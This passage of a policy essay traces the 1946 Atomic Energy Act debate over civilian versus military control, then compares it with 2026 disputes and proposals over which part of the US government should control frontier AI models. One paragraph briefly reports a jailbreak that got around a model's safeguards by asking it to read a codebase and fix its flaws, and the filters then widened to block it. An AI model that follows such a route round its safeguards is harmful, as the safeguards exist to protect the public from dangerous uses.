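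His evidence came from a mission he had assembled himself, and he was badly wrong. Radiation sickness killed thousands of people in the two cities, many of them after weeks of illness. The senators could compare his account only with press reports that he had dismissed. A civilian agency that built bombs might also have been tempted to play down their effects, so the episode supports the case for outside investigators at least as strongly as the case for civilian commissioners.

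Groves objected to the military's small role in McMahon's bill and to civilian custody of the bombs. The first objection was reasonable, because a commission that decided how many bombs to make, and of what type, would need to know what the armed forces could carry and how they expected to fight. The bill as introduced gave the services no regular way to tell it. But the commission could get such advice without letting officers make the decisions, and Congress later added a body to provide it.

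Civilian custody of the weapons was harder to defend. A force that may have to use a weapon at short notice has good reason to want it close by, with crews who have handled it. If a civilian agency holds the weapon, the handover takes time and two organizations have to get it right. McMahon's supporters could answer that the president would decide on any use and could order the commission to deliver the weapons first, a power that the final bill spelled out. They thought a short delay was acceptable if it ensured that no commander could act alone. Nobody could say in 1946 how long the delay would be, or whether civilian guards would really stop a determined commander.

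Groves's preference for part-time commissioners strengthened this premise, because such commissioners would have relied on a permanent staff that the May–Johnson bill would have allowed military officers to lead.

### Military management at home would undercut international control

Many of the scientists cared more about an international agreement than about any domestic law. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada had proposed that the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. Szilard and his colleagues feared that if Congress left the program under military influence, other governments would conclude that the United States meant to guard the atom as a weapon, and would build their own. McMahon suggested inviting an international audience to the coming bomb test so that the world's statesmen could see how terrible the weapon was.

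Groves told the Senate committee that domestic legislation and international control "can and should logically be separated". This was a sound reason to pass some law without waiting for diplomacy, but Groves did not address the scientists' point. They also wanted a law, and were arguing about which kind would make a treaty easier to reach.

There were two versions of that argument. The practical one was that an agreement would require someone to admit inspectors, limit production and exchange information, and that a civilian commission with clear legal powers could do this more easily than a military organization used to secrecy. The weaker one depended on how the arrangement would look to foreigners. Stalin had put Lavrenty Beria, head of his secret police, in charge of the Soviet atomic effort in August 1945, and it is hard to believe Stalin would have slowed it because the Americans appointed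 civilians. Hinnershitz concludes that Cold War tensions made international control virtually impossible in any case. Scientists in the winter of 1945 could not know this, but of their four premises this one gave the least reason to prefer McMahon's bill.

### Working freedom and public control

The scientists made two arguments, which they did not always keep separate. The first was about their own work. They wanted to publish, choose their problems and talk to colleagues, including foreign ones, without risking prison. The second was the constitutional argument that the people who controlled so powerful a weapon should answer to elected officials, and that the armed forces should not make policy for themselves.

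The first clearly mattered to them, as Szilard's October testimony about young scientists had shown. According to EBSCO, scientists who had chafed under Groves's rules worked to keep security restrictions to a minimum. Condon had left Los Alamos in 1943 after only a few weeks, partly because of those rules. The scientists had a personal interest in the outcome, as the War Department did, so senators had reason to check their claims about secrecy with some care.

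It would be unfair to explain the scientists' campaign by that interest alone. In July 1945, before there was a bill to oppose, Szilard and other project scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he first published the surrender terms and gave Japan a chance to accept them. Urey's proposed ban on atomic weapons would have ended much of the work that he and his colleagues knew best. Scientists' wish to publish can also serve the public, since people outside the government cannot judge a program they know nothing about.

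The two arguments have different remedies, though. Putting civilians in charge would resolve the constitutional objection without making physicists any freer to publish. If a general ran the program and let its scientists publish almost everything, they might be content, but the constitutional objection would remain.

The arguments against the May–Johnson bill conflicted over legislative scrutiny. Many American scientists were wary of all government control of research. National Academies Press' *The Postwar Organization of Science* describes a fear that science would lose its freedom in peacetime under agencies exposed to "continual legislative scrutiny", competition for funds and political pressure. But the Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners had objected that the bill lacked legislative scrutiny. A commission that answered to Congress would have to explain its research spending to politicians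 who might not see the point of it, and this would affect the researchers. Few people raised this problem in 1945, perhaps because both arguments were reasons to oppose the bill.

McMahon's bill, which the scientists supported, also gave those who had objected to nationalization less than they wanted. It put a government commission in control of producing fissile material, on which much of their research would depend. They accepted this because they thought the material too dangerous for private owners, and they relied on the bill's liberal clauses on information to protect their work.

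### Truman's letter, point by point

On February 1, 1946, Truman sent McMahon a letter with five recommendations while McMahon's committee was holding hearings on the bill. The White House published the letter the next day (Truman Library, 1946).

Truman wanted only civilians on the commission, and called this "in accord with established American principles embodied in our statutes since 1870", a reference to the law barring military officers from civil posts. He added that former military personnel should remain eligible. He rejected Groves's advice by calling it essential that the commissioners serve full-time. He also preferred three commissioners rather than McMahon's five, because he thought larger bodies were unwieldy.

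Second, he recommended that the government be the only owner and producer of fissile material, with no private patents in that field. He did not extend this monopoly to ordinary ores from which such material could be derived. "The disadvantages of Government monopoly are small", he wrote, compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or make substances that affected the whole country's safety. The letter makes it fairly clear that he had been warning reporters about a private monopoly in October.

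The third point covered devices that used atomic energy, such as a future power plant. Companies could patent these, but patent owners would have to license them to others for a royalty that the government would keep reasonable. No single firm could then monopolize the technology, and inventors would still have a reason to invest in it. This gave private industry a larger role than the scientists' campaign had, since the scientists' complaints were mostly about research.

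Fourth, Truman asked for "genuine freedom to conduct independent research" and for a guarantee that controls on information would not stifle scientific progress. He also wanted the commission to coordinate its research with the National Science Foundation that Congress was then considering. These parts of the letter were the closest to the scientists' interest in their own working freedom, but they were also the vaguest, because he did not say what the commission could keep secret or who would settle a dispute about it.

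His last recommendation took the scientists' side against Groves on the link between domestic and foreign policy. He expected each of the other provisions to help bring about an international arrangement, and he wanted the commission to be ready to carry out any agreement at once, including its rules on inspection and the production of fissile material.

Truman did not mention custody of the bombs. He also did not say how long the commissioners should serve, whether he could dismiss them, or how the armed forces should make their needs known to an all-civilian commission. Groves had complained about custody and the military's small role, and Truman gave McMahon no answer to either complaint. In the committee the following month, Vandenberg took up the military's role.

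## The compromise of 1946 and what the Act said

On February 16, 1946, two weeks after the White House published Truman's letter to McMahon, American newspapers reported that Canada had broken up a Soviet spy ring. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected the previous September with papers that exposed the ring. One of its sources was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian branch of the atomic project and had given a Soviet officer small samples of uranium. McMahon's committee was still holding hearings on his bill, and by the end of spring the bill no longer contained the clauses that let scientific information circulate freely.

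### From "Dissemination" to "Control"

The Senate committee's members were more conservative than the scientists from the start and worried more about protecting "the secret" than about scientific freedom. News of Soviet espionage in January and February reinforced that leaning. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, traced this change in an appendix to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

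Nunn May was a trusted insider, and British law already made what he did a crime. A rule about what professors could publish would not have stopped him, so his case was a better argument for investigating staff than for restricting journals. But it counted against the scientists' claim that there was little worth hiding. The Soviet Union had taken real risks to get this material, which suggests that its physicists expected it to save them time.

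Secretary of War Patterson raised a more technical concern with the committee. McMahon's bill relied on the Espionage Act of 1917 to protect sensitive technical information. Patterson pointed out that this law did not clearly forbid present or former government employees from passing on military information in conversation or personal letters unless prosecutors could show subversive intent. He also said it did not cover information of military value that private persons had discovered for themselves. If he was right, the bill would have failed to protect even the information its drafters wanted to keep secret.

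The bill's distinction between basic science and related technical information also caused problems. Basic science included theoretical knowledge and "all results capable of accomplishment", while the processes for achieving those results counted as technical. A physicist could therefore have announced that a reactor produces plutonium but might have had to keep the method of extracting it secret.

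An episode from 1940 shows why this line would have been hard to maintain. American scientists measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, found that graphite would work well in a reactor, and chose not to publish. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information* that the German effort might have gone differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Under McMahon's definition, that result would almost certainly have counted as basic science.

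In April the committee gave up the distinction. It replaced the text of section 9 with a new section 10 and changed the title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". It also made common defense and security the "paramount objective" of the whole law. One draft would have let the Secretaries of War and Navy write their own further rules on military information, but Congress left that power out of the Act.

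### Information that is secret from the start

The committee replaced the two categories with one, "restricted data," which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the Commission decided it could publish without harming the common defense and security.

Any fact that fit the Act's definition of restricted data was secret from the moment someone discovered it, and the Commission could decide only whether to release it. Ordinarily, a government document becomes secret when an official decides that it is sensitive and marks it. Officials later called restricted data "born classified". Hewlett thought the rule grew naturally out of the wartime project, in which everything had been secret, including the project's existence.

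The definition did not mention who had produced the data, so on its face it applied to a private citizen working at home. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised the Commission that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover private work, but he admitted that applying the section to it was "not lacking in difficulties". He suggested that Congress remove the doubt by adding a few words about the source of the information. The Commission forwarded his letter to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but nothing came of it. A law review article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted in 1980 argued instead that Congress had in mind information that the government owned and controlled. Patterson's complaint about private discoveries makes Clark's reading somewhat more likely, since the senators had heard it before they wrote the definition.

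Under the rule, nearly every one of the hundreds of thousands of documents from the wartime project needed a review before anyone outside could read it, and the Commission took more than a year to release a substantial number. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on research in mathematics, instrumentation, and much of physics and biology. It still withheld research on the fission process, weapons, and the properties of elements above atomic number 90, which include uranium (92) and plutonium (94). Physicists therefore could not do open work on either element or on reactor design.

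Quist quotes two commentators who compared the section to the magic of a tribe that walls up its war god's image for fear that someone will copy it. The comparison is unfair to the senators in one respect, because they had tried to separate the science from the weapon and had found, as the graphite case suggests, that some of the science was useful to a weapons program.

The rule was only partly a victory for the Army, because it let civilians decide who could learn facts that the armed forces needed for their own planning. The Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information explains that the Act gave the Commission unilateral authority over restricted data, and only people whom the Commission had cleared could receive it.

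### Two versions of Vandenberg's amendment

Arthur Vandenberg did not want officers running the program, but he thought the services should have a guaranteed hearing. In March the committee adopted his amendment creating a military liaison board, over McMahon's opposition.

The first version of the amendment required the commission to consult the board on every atomic matter that the board itself judged to bear on the common defense and security, and the board could take its objections to the president. In 1946 almost any atomic matter bore on defense in some way, including a university's request for plutonium, a visit from a foreign physicist, or a paper about a new isotope. The officers would have had no vote, but they could have delayed almost anything and forced the commissioners to defend routine decisions at the White House. The scientists' federation and its civic allies, who had just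 seen Truman endorse civilian control, attacked the amendment as a disguised return to military control, and letters poured in to the committee.

Vandenberg agreed to narrower wording in early April. The version that became law covers matters that the Military Liaison Committee "deems to relate to military applications". Its examples include work on bombs from design to storage and use, the share of fissile material that goes to military research, and controls on weapons information.

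Changing a few words mattered a good deal because the senators were also making common defense and security the paramount objective of the entire law. A board with authority over everything related to that objective would have had authority over everything the Commission did. But the protesters did not win every point. The liaison committee still decided for itself what counted as a military application, so an assertive group of officers could interpret the phrase broadly.

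According to Time, the senators also had one last "hot wrangle" before the committee finished its work, over whether the commissioners should be civilians or military men. The civilian side prevailed, and the Senate passed the bill by voice vote on June 1.

### The House and the conference

The bill then went to Andrew May's Military Affairs Committee, where May gave it more time than he had given his own bill. The hearings ran from June 11 to June 26, according to their catalogue entry. May reported the bill to the full House on July 10 (May, 1946, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946*).

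On the floor, conservatives charged that the bill was a liberal plot to give the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Among the amendments Hewlett lists, one would have returned the whole project to military control for five more years, and another would have required all five commissioners to agree before any information left the restricted category. Many of these amendments failed, usually by small margins. A motion to send the bill back to committee, which would probably have killed it, failed by only nine votes.

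The House did pass some changes. The Senate's text had allowed the United States to share information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries. Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, argued that this amounted to promising industrial secrets in advance, and the House struck out the provision by 99 votes to 94, according to *Industrial Uses* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Evening Star. The House also voted to put one military representative on the Commission.

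On July 20 the House passed its version by 265 votes to 79. The bill had been in more danger than that margin suggests. Its critics had already won several amendments, including ones that put a military officer on the Commission and tightened secrecy, so many members who disliked McMahon's approach could vote for it.

A House-Senate conference committee settled the differences. Time reported that the senators, led by Vandenberg, held firm on an all-civilian Commission and that the House backed down. Vandenberg was well placed to insist on this because he was a prominent Republican and had written the liaison amendment, so nobody could plausibly accuse him of ignoring the armed forces. Congress's approaching adjournment also helped, since without a law the Army would have gone on running the program under its wartime powers. May himself submitted the conference report on July 25, and both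 houses accepted it the next day.

A single officer among five commissioners might not have changed many decisions. The other commissioners could always have outvoted him, whereas the liaison committee had a right to information and a route to the president. But he would have voted on everything, including research and industry, while expecting to return to a service that had a stake in the outcome.

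The House got more of what it wanted on secrecy. The Act allowed the death penalty for disclosing restricted data, but only if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. It also banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards were in place. The ban made no exception for Britain, a partner in the wartime project, and the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says this caused a substantial rift between the two countries.

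### The organization in the text

The bill that the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy had rewritten became Public Law 585. Its second section set up a Commission of five members, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. Three members made a quorum. The president chose the chairman, who received $17,500 a year, and the others received $15,000. None could hold any other job. The first members would serve for two years. Later terms would be staggered so that one five-year appointment ended each year.

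The Act does not explicitly require the commissioners to be civilians. It did not need to, because the 1870 law already barred serving Army officers from civil office. Congress waived that law and some related ones only for the director of the Division of Military Application. Former officers remained eligible for the Commission, as Truman had asked. One of the first five members, the financier Lewis Strauss, had become a rear admiral in the naval reserve.

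A general manager handled administration. He had only the functions that the Commission gave him, so he was weaker than the administrator Groves had wanted. But the president appointed him with the Senate's consent, and the commissioners could only make recommendations about hiring or removing him, so a general manager who disagreed with them might have looked to the White House for support.

Below the general manager were divisions of research, production, engineering and military application. The Commission appointed all four directors, and the Act required the director of military application to be a member of the armed forces. He kept his rank, and the Commission paid him the difference between his military pay and a director's $14,000 salary. An officer could therefore manage weapons work from inside the Commission, but civilians selected him and decided his division's powers.

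For scientific advice, the president appointed nine people "from civilian life" to a General Advisory Committee. They served six-year terms, met at least four times a year, and received $50 for each day of work. The committee gave a role to the eminent part-timers whom Groves had wanted, but they could only advise, so the full-time commissioners could work even when committee members were unavailable.

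The Secretaries of War and Navy decided how many representatives to send to the Military Liaison Committee. The Commission had to keep the committee fully informed about military applications. The committee had to tell the Commission about the services' own atomic activities and could also make written recommendations.

If the Commission rejected a recommendation from the liaison committee, the officers could appeal. Suppose the commissioners assigned a batch of plutonium to research and the committee wanted it for bombs. The committee could refer the decision to the two secretaries if it concluded that the decision was adverse to their departments' responsibilities. If either secretary agreed, he could take the matter to the president, whose decision was final. The officers had no veto and needed a civilian secretary's support to reach the president. The Act did not require the Commission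 to wait while an appeal was pending.

The Act gave Truman and his successors a strong position. At least once a year, the president had to decide how much fissile material the Commission would produce, and the Commission had to get his express consent to make bombs. The Commission received all existing weapons, but the president could order it to deliver them to the armed forces, or authorize the armed forces to make their own. Congress put the bombs in civilian custody at first and left the president to decide whether they stayed there. The Act does not specify who could order their use, as Wellerstein notes in The President and the Bomb.

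| | May–Johnson bill | McMahon bill as introduced | The 1946 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nine commissioners | Five commissioners | Five commissioners, with Senate consent |
| Hours | Part-time, under a full-time administrator | Full-time | Full-time, with no outside work |
| Removal | President's power limited | Apparently at the president's pleasure | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
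| Military role | Officers eligible as administrator and deputy; advisory board on military applications | No exemption for serving officers and no regular channel for advice | Officer heads the Division of Military Application; liaison committee with a route of appeal |
| Custody of weapons | Unclear | The commission | The Commission, unless the president orders delivery |
| Secrecy | Commission's security rules, with prison terms | Basic science free; technical information under the Espionage Act | All restricted data secret until released; death penalty possible |
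| Oversight | Government audit, with some spending details withheld | No dedicated committee in Congress | Joint Committee with subpoena power; reports twice a year |

### What each side won

McMahon's side won the dispute the public had followed. Full-time civilians would hold the senior offices, a civilian agency would run the plants, and the Army would hand over the bombs. The scientists also got some protection for research. The Commission had to support work outside the government and distribute enough fissile material for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for a bomb. Conant had asked for a similar measurable limit in July 1945.

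They did much worse on secrecy. Stephanie Hinnershitz, in her National WWII Museum article, concludes that they succeeded in their broader mission and that the government relaxed its restrictions on sharing scientific knowledge. The first claim is reasonable if the mission was to remove the Army from control, but the second is hard to reconcile with the Act. The Act set the same maximum penalties as the May–Johnson bill, ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, for anyone who disclosed restricted data with reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. People who intended that result faced heavier penalties. The state-of-mind requirement gave a careless professor some protection, but he still had to be careful about an enormous range of information.

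The War Department lost the administrator's office and custody of the bombs, which would have kept soldiers in day-to-day control. But Groves's complaint that the military had too small a role was now weak, because an officer would direct weapons work, and the services would be kept informed of the Commission's military activities and could challenge its decisions. The Act also relieved the War Department of the program, as Patterson had told Congress the department wanted.

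Some of the May–Johnson bill's protections for experts also survived, although few people had campaigned for them. The president could remove commissioners only for stated causes. Congress could let the Commission account for part of its spending by its own certificate, and the Commission could hire outside civil service rules, as Bush had wanted. The important addition was the Joint Committee, nine senators and nine representatives whom the Commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners had complained that a secret commission would escape outside review. Congress responded by giving the committee's members access to the secrets, but the public had to rely on what those members and the Commission chose to release.

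## Present views on who should control frontier AI held by the state

Unlike the bombs of 1946, the leading American frontier models belong to private companies, and no statute specifies which part of the government would control one if the state held it. During 2026, however, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) each began to direct what companies did with their models, each using a different kind of power.

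People who argue about state control of AI often fail to distinguish four powers: testing, regulating, owning and commanding. Testing shows officials what a model can do, but alone it gives them no authority to act on the result. Regulating means setting conditions that every developer of a certain kind must meet, with penalties for those who don't. Owning means holding either the model weights or shares in the company that has them. Commanding means deciding what a particular model does, by ordering a use, forbidding one or having the company switch it off.

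Under the 1946 Act, the government owned the fissile material and the bombs, and the president decided how many bombs to make and who would keep them. With AI, ownership and control can be separate. A government that owns a tenth of a company's shares might have no say over any particular use of the company's model, and an official with the right legal order can shut down a model in which the government owns nothing.

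### How officials directed private models in 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started with a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and in late February he gave the company a few days to agree. He said that if it refused, he might label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them first.

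Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that his company was a danger to national security and the other that its model was indispensable. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation but did not use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

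Both sides had a reasonable point. Hegseth could argue that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. The contractors who ran Oak Ridge and Hanford had no say over the use of the bombs. Anthropic could answer that a company may decline to sell a service it thinks dangerous, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Using the Defense Production Act would have removed Anthropic's choice, but it is unclear whether the Act covers this case, because an order to supply an existing product ahead of other orders is quite different from an order to change what the product will do.

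The administration later wrote its position into policy in NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI and national security issued in early June. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, who called the memorandum a "study in conflicting impulses". The government wants as much commercial AI as it can get but fears the choices contractors build into it.

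A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, reproduced much of the company's statement and recorded when his own access ended. His script, which sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, failed at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the directive arrived.

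The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concern with the White House. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

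Anthropic then expanded its classifiers, the automatic filters that block risky requests, until they blocked the request in more than 99 percent of trials. It warned that the filters would also block some ordinary coding and debugging. The department lifted the controls on Mythos on June 26 and on Fable on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve" the model. No law requires a company to get such approval before selling a model to Americans.

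Export control is a form of regulation that normally applies to a class of goods, but the department used it to issue a command about two named models from one company. The security specialist Alex Stamos pointed out that the department's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had thought well of the earlier safeguards, so the officials who tested the model were evidently not the ones who made the decision about it. The directive was also hard to reconcile with the previous week's memorandum. Just Security notes that allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and that Washington had now forced a vendor to treat them in a way it insisted no vendor should be able to treat the United States.

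The NSA, which breaks codes and intercepts communications, seems to have issued no formal order. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their models were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

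Accounts differ on how far the companies complied. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them paused. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three did, according to Geo News' version of the report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said Google's research had practically stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been holding off since October. Faisal (2026), citing the New York Times, reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

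The NSA has since drafted rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limit what customers can do with the models in cryptography, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One of its sources said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer read it. The restricted data rule of 1946 could have barred a physicist from reading their own work in the same way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the agency's role. He told a podcast that the government was right to keep for itself the decision about who sees such work and when.

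VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but mostly approves. If he is right, officials already control some frontier models before the public has heard of them.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and its directors have been military officers. But its work on AI comes under a civilian, because in October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). An elected official therefore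 makes the final decisions, as Truman did in August 1945, but Congress has not decided which agency should do the work.

### A defense-led project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a defense project in "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within a few years, and thinks a lead of months in developing it could decide a war. In 2024 he predicted that the government would be running some kind of project by 2027 or 2028. In his view, the government need not employ the researchers directly. The AI companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government and the cloud computing providers.

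His first argument concerns the chain of command. If superintelligence is the most powerful weapon in existence, he writes, no chief executive should control it alone, any more than he should have his own nuclear arsenal. Courts, laws, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government's use of force. The structures that AI companies set up to restrain themselves, he says, failed their first test. He is probably thinking of OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

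Aschenbrenner's other main argument is security, which he thinks might be sufficient on its own. He doubts that any private company could hold off a determined Chinese effort to steal a model's weights. Protecting them would take intensive vetting, constant monitoring of staff, secure rooms and physical protection for data centers, much of which only a government can provide. He adds that competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to do so. He concedes that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent".

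The security argument is strong, but it supports government protection more clearly than Defense Department control, since the civilian Atomic Energy Commission also guarded weapon designs. His point about the chain of command is a good reason to want public authority over a weapon, but not necessarily military control, since the 1946 Act provided that authority through the president while taking the program away from the Army. One safeguard he relies on might also weaken. Officers can refuse an illegal order because commanders need people to carry it out, and a sufficiently capable AI system could reduce that need.

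A more modest version gives the Army the job that Groves's engineers had. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Major General Jake Kwon and the defense scholar Benjamin Jensen argue that the Army's contribution to the bomb was to build and secure the places where scientists could work. They would have the Army speed up the construction of data centers and power plants, using extra reservists for short periods, and help companies defend these sites against spies. They accept that AI requires a wide network of firms more than secluded laboratories. Their plan is much easier to reconcile with civilian control than Aschenbrenner's project, because companies would keep the models and officers would have no special claim to decide what the models do.

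Congress has approached the idea by asking for studies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts across most fields. The defense authorization act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed going further in the next year's act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, including its chain of command, location, staff and defenses against espionage. The officer would also draw on the Energy Department's handling of restricted data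 to find ways to keep dangerous models from spreading.

Harrigan's text does not authorize such a project, and it requires annual reports to the armed services committees. But under it, the Pentagon would judge whether it should lead. McMahon's supporters objected to this kind of arrangement in 1946. They argued that an armed service has a stake in decisions about its own decisive weapon. Congress would learn more from a study that compared a defense project with a civilian one and was written by someone with no prospect of running either.

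### A civilian science agency

The Energy Department is the obvious civilian candidate, since it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories and weapons work. It has experience keeping secrets, running very large machines and managing the contractors who employ most of the scientists. Its own large AI program, the Genesis Mission, combines its supercomputers, scientific data and AI capabilities in one research system. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page updated since, also describes adversarial testing, in which staff try to get dangerous results from a model, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyber threats to the power grid.

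Two bills would build on this testing. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the ATOMIC Act in 2026. It would have the national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks before companies release them. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026), the bill counts a model as advanced if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it applies to the largest developers. Its list of "AI nuclear incidents" includes the generation of restricted data. Congress created that category in 1946 to cover secrets regardless of who produced them, and the bill would extend it to secrets produced by AI.

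Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said the bill's research would show what a model could do, but "that's not putting guardrails on it". Lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. This order is defensible, because a regulator without test results would be guessing. But a laboratory that found a serious danger would need somebody with authority to act on it, and in June an export-control office held that authority.

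Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program before releasing an advanced model. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would also have the department draw up options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. A single civilian department could therefore move from testing models to owning them, though only if Congress agreed to the later steps.

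In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (2025) recommend a more ambitious and more open project, modeled on the Apollo program. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which was a secret military program with one purpose, Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology that both industry and the armed forces used. Each program cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, equal to some $100 billion now. Martell's doubts about a secret military project carry some weight because he was the first person to hold the Pentagon office that Harrigan's amendment would put in charge.

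They expect AI to be useful in so many fields that the country that spreads it best will gain more than the country that invents it first. People will adopt it only if they trust it, and a secret program would damage that trust. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has caused 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years, but its association with the bomb helped turn the public against it. Their program would pay for education, medical uses, new research methods, safety work and power plants. They also worry that a project on the wartime model would start a race with China in very large construction, at which China excels.

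The comparison with Apollo works less well for the most dangerous models. Foreign engineers could watch a moon launch without obtaining the rocket, but anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model. Chessen and Martell partly accept this, since they call the most expensive models critical national assets that need protection from theft. Their open program would then have a closed part, and they do not explain who would run it. The Energy Department is a civilian agency, but it makes nuclear warheads, so weapons work might still come first if it ran a frontier model. It would also be testing companies' models while building its own AI systems.

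### A new independent commission

The best-known American proposals for an independent AI body would create a regulator. In 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that an independent oversight body license companies that develop advanced models. A commission that held a frontier model, as the Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs, would be a much larger step, and its advocates would have to rely mainly on the atomic precedent.

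Advocates of a commission would have a good case, because each existing agency has some other interest in the result. The Pentagon wants to use the models, the Energy Department builds its own AI systems, the Commerce Department looks after American trade, and the NSA wants to break foreign codes and protect American ones. A commission could have a single job, full-time members confirmed by the Senate, and a technical staff that stayed when administrations changed.

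The events of 2026 strengthen the case for one body with a written mandate. Within a few months, Anthropic faced a defense secretary who thought its safeguards too strict and a commerce department that thought them too weak. Neither was applying a published standard. Just Security concludes that such wild swings are further evidence of the need for a regulatory system that companies and other governments can plan around. A single body would at least have had to reconcile these positions before it gave orders.

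Two arguments against a new AI commission are that it would take time to set up and that experts would be hard to hire. Congress took ten months to get from the May–Johnson bill to the 1946 Act, and the Atomic Energy Commission assumed control five months later. It inherited plants, contracts and a trained workforce from the Army. An AI commission would inherit very little unless the government had already acquired a model, and it would have to compete for staff with companies that pay extremely well. VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency capable of testing the best models, but this probably overstates its advantage, since the Energy and Commerce Departments also test models. A commission would still have to borrow staff from all three at first, and it might come to see AI as they do.

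### Public ownership for democratic reasons

The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalization from the left. His October 2026 column, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men. Some of the companies' own researchers think it might kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Ackerman allows that such forecasts may be exaggerated to raise share prices, but says outsiders cannot tell because they cannot see what happens inside the companies.

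Ackerman also objects that the companies are writing their own rules. By his account, Anthropic's draft of a federal bill would let regulators block a model over the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. His larger point is that the public bears the risk, but a company has proposed how much of it the public should accept. That is true even though any safety law needs a threshold, and a threshold for blocking a release does not mean that the company approves of smaller harms.

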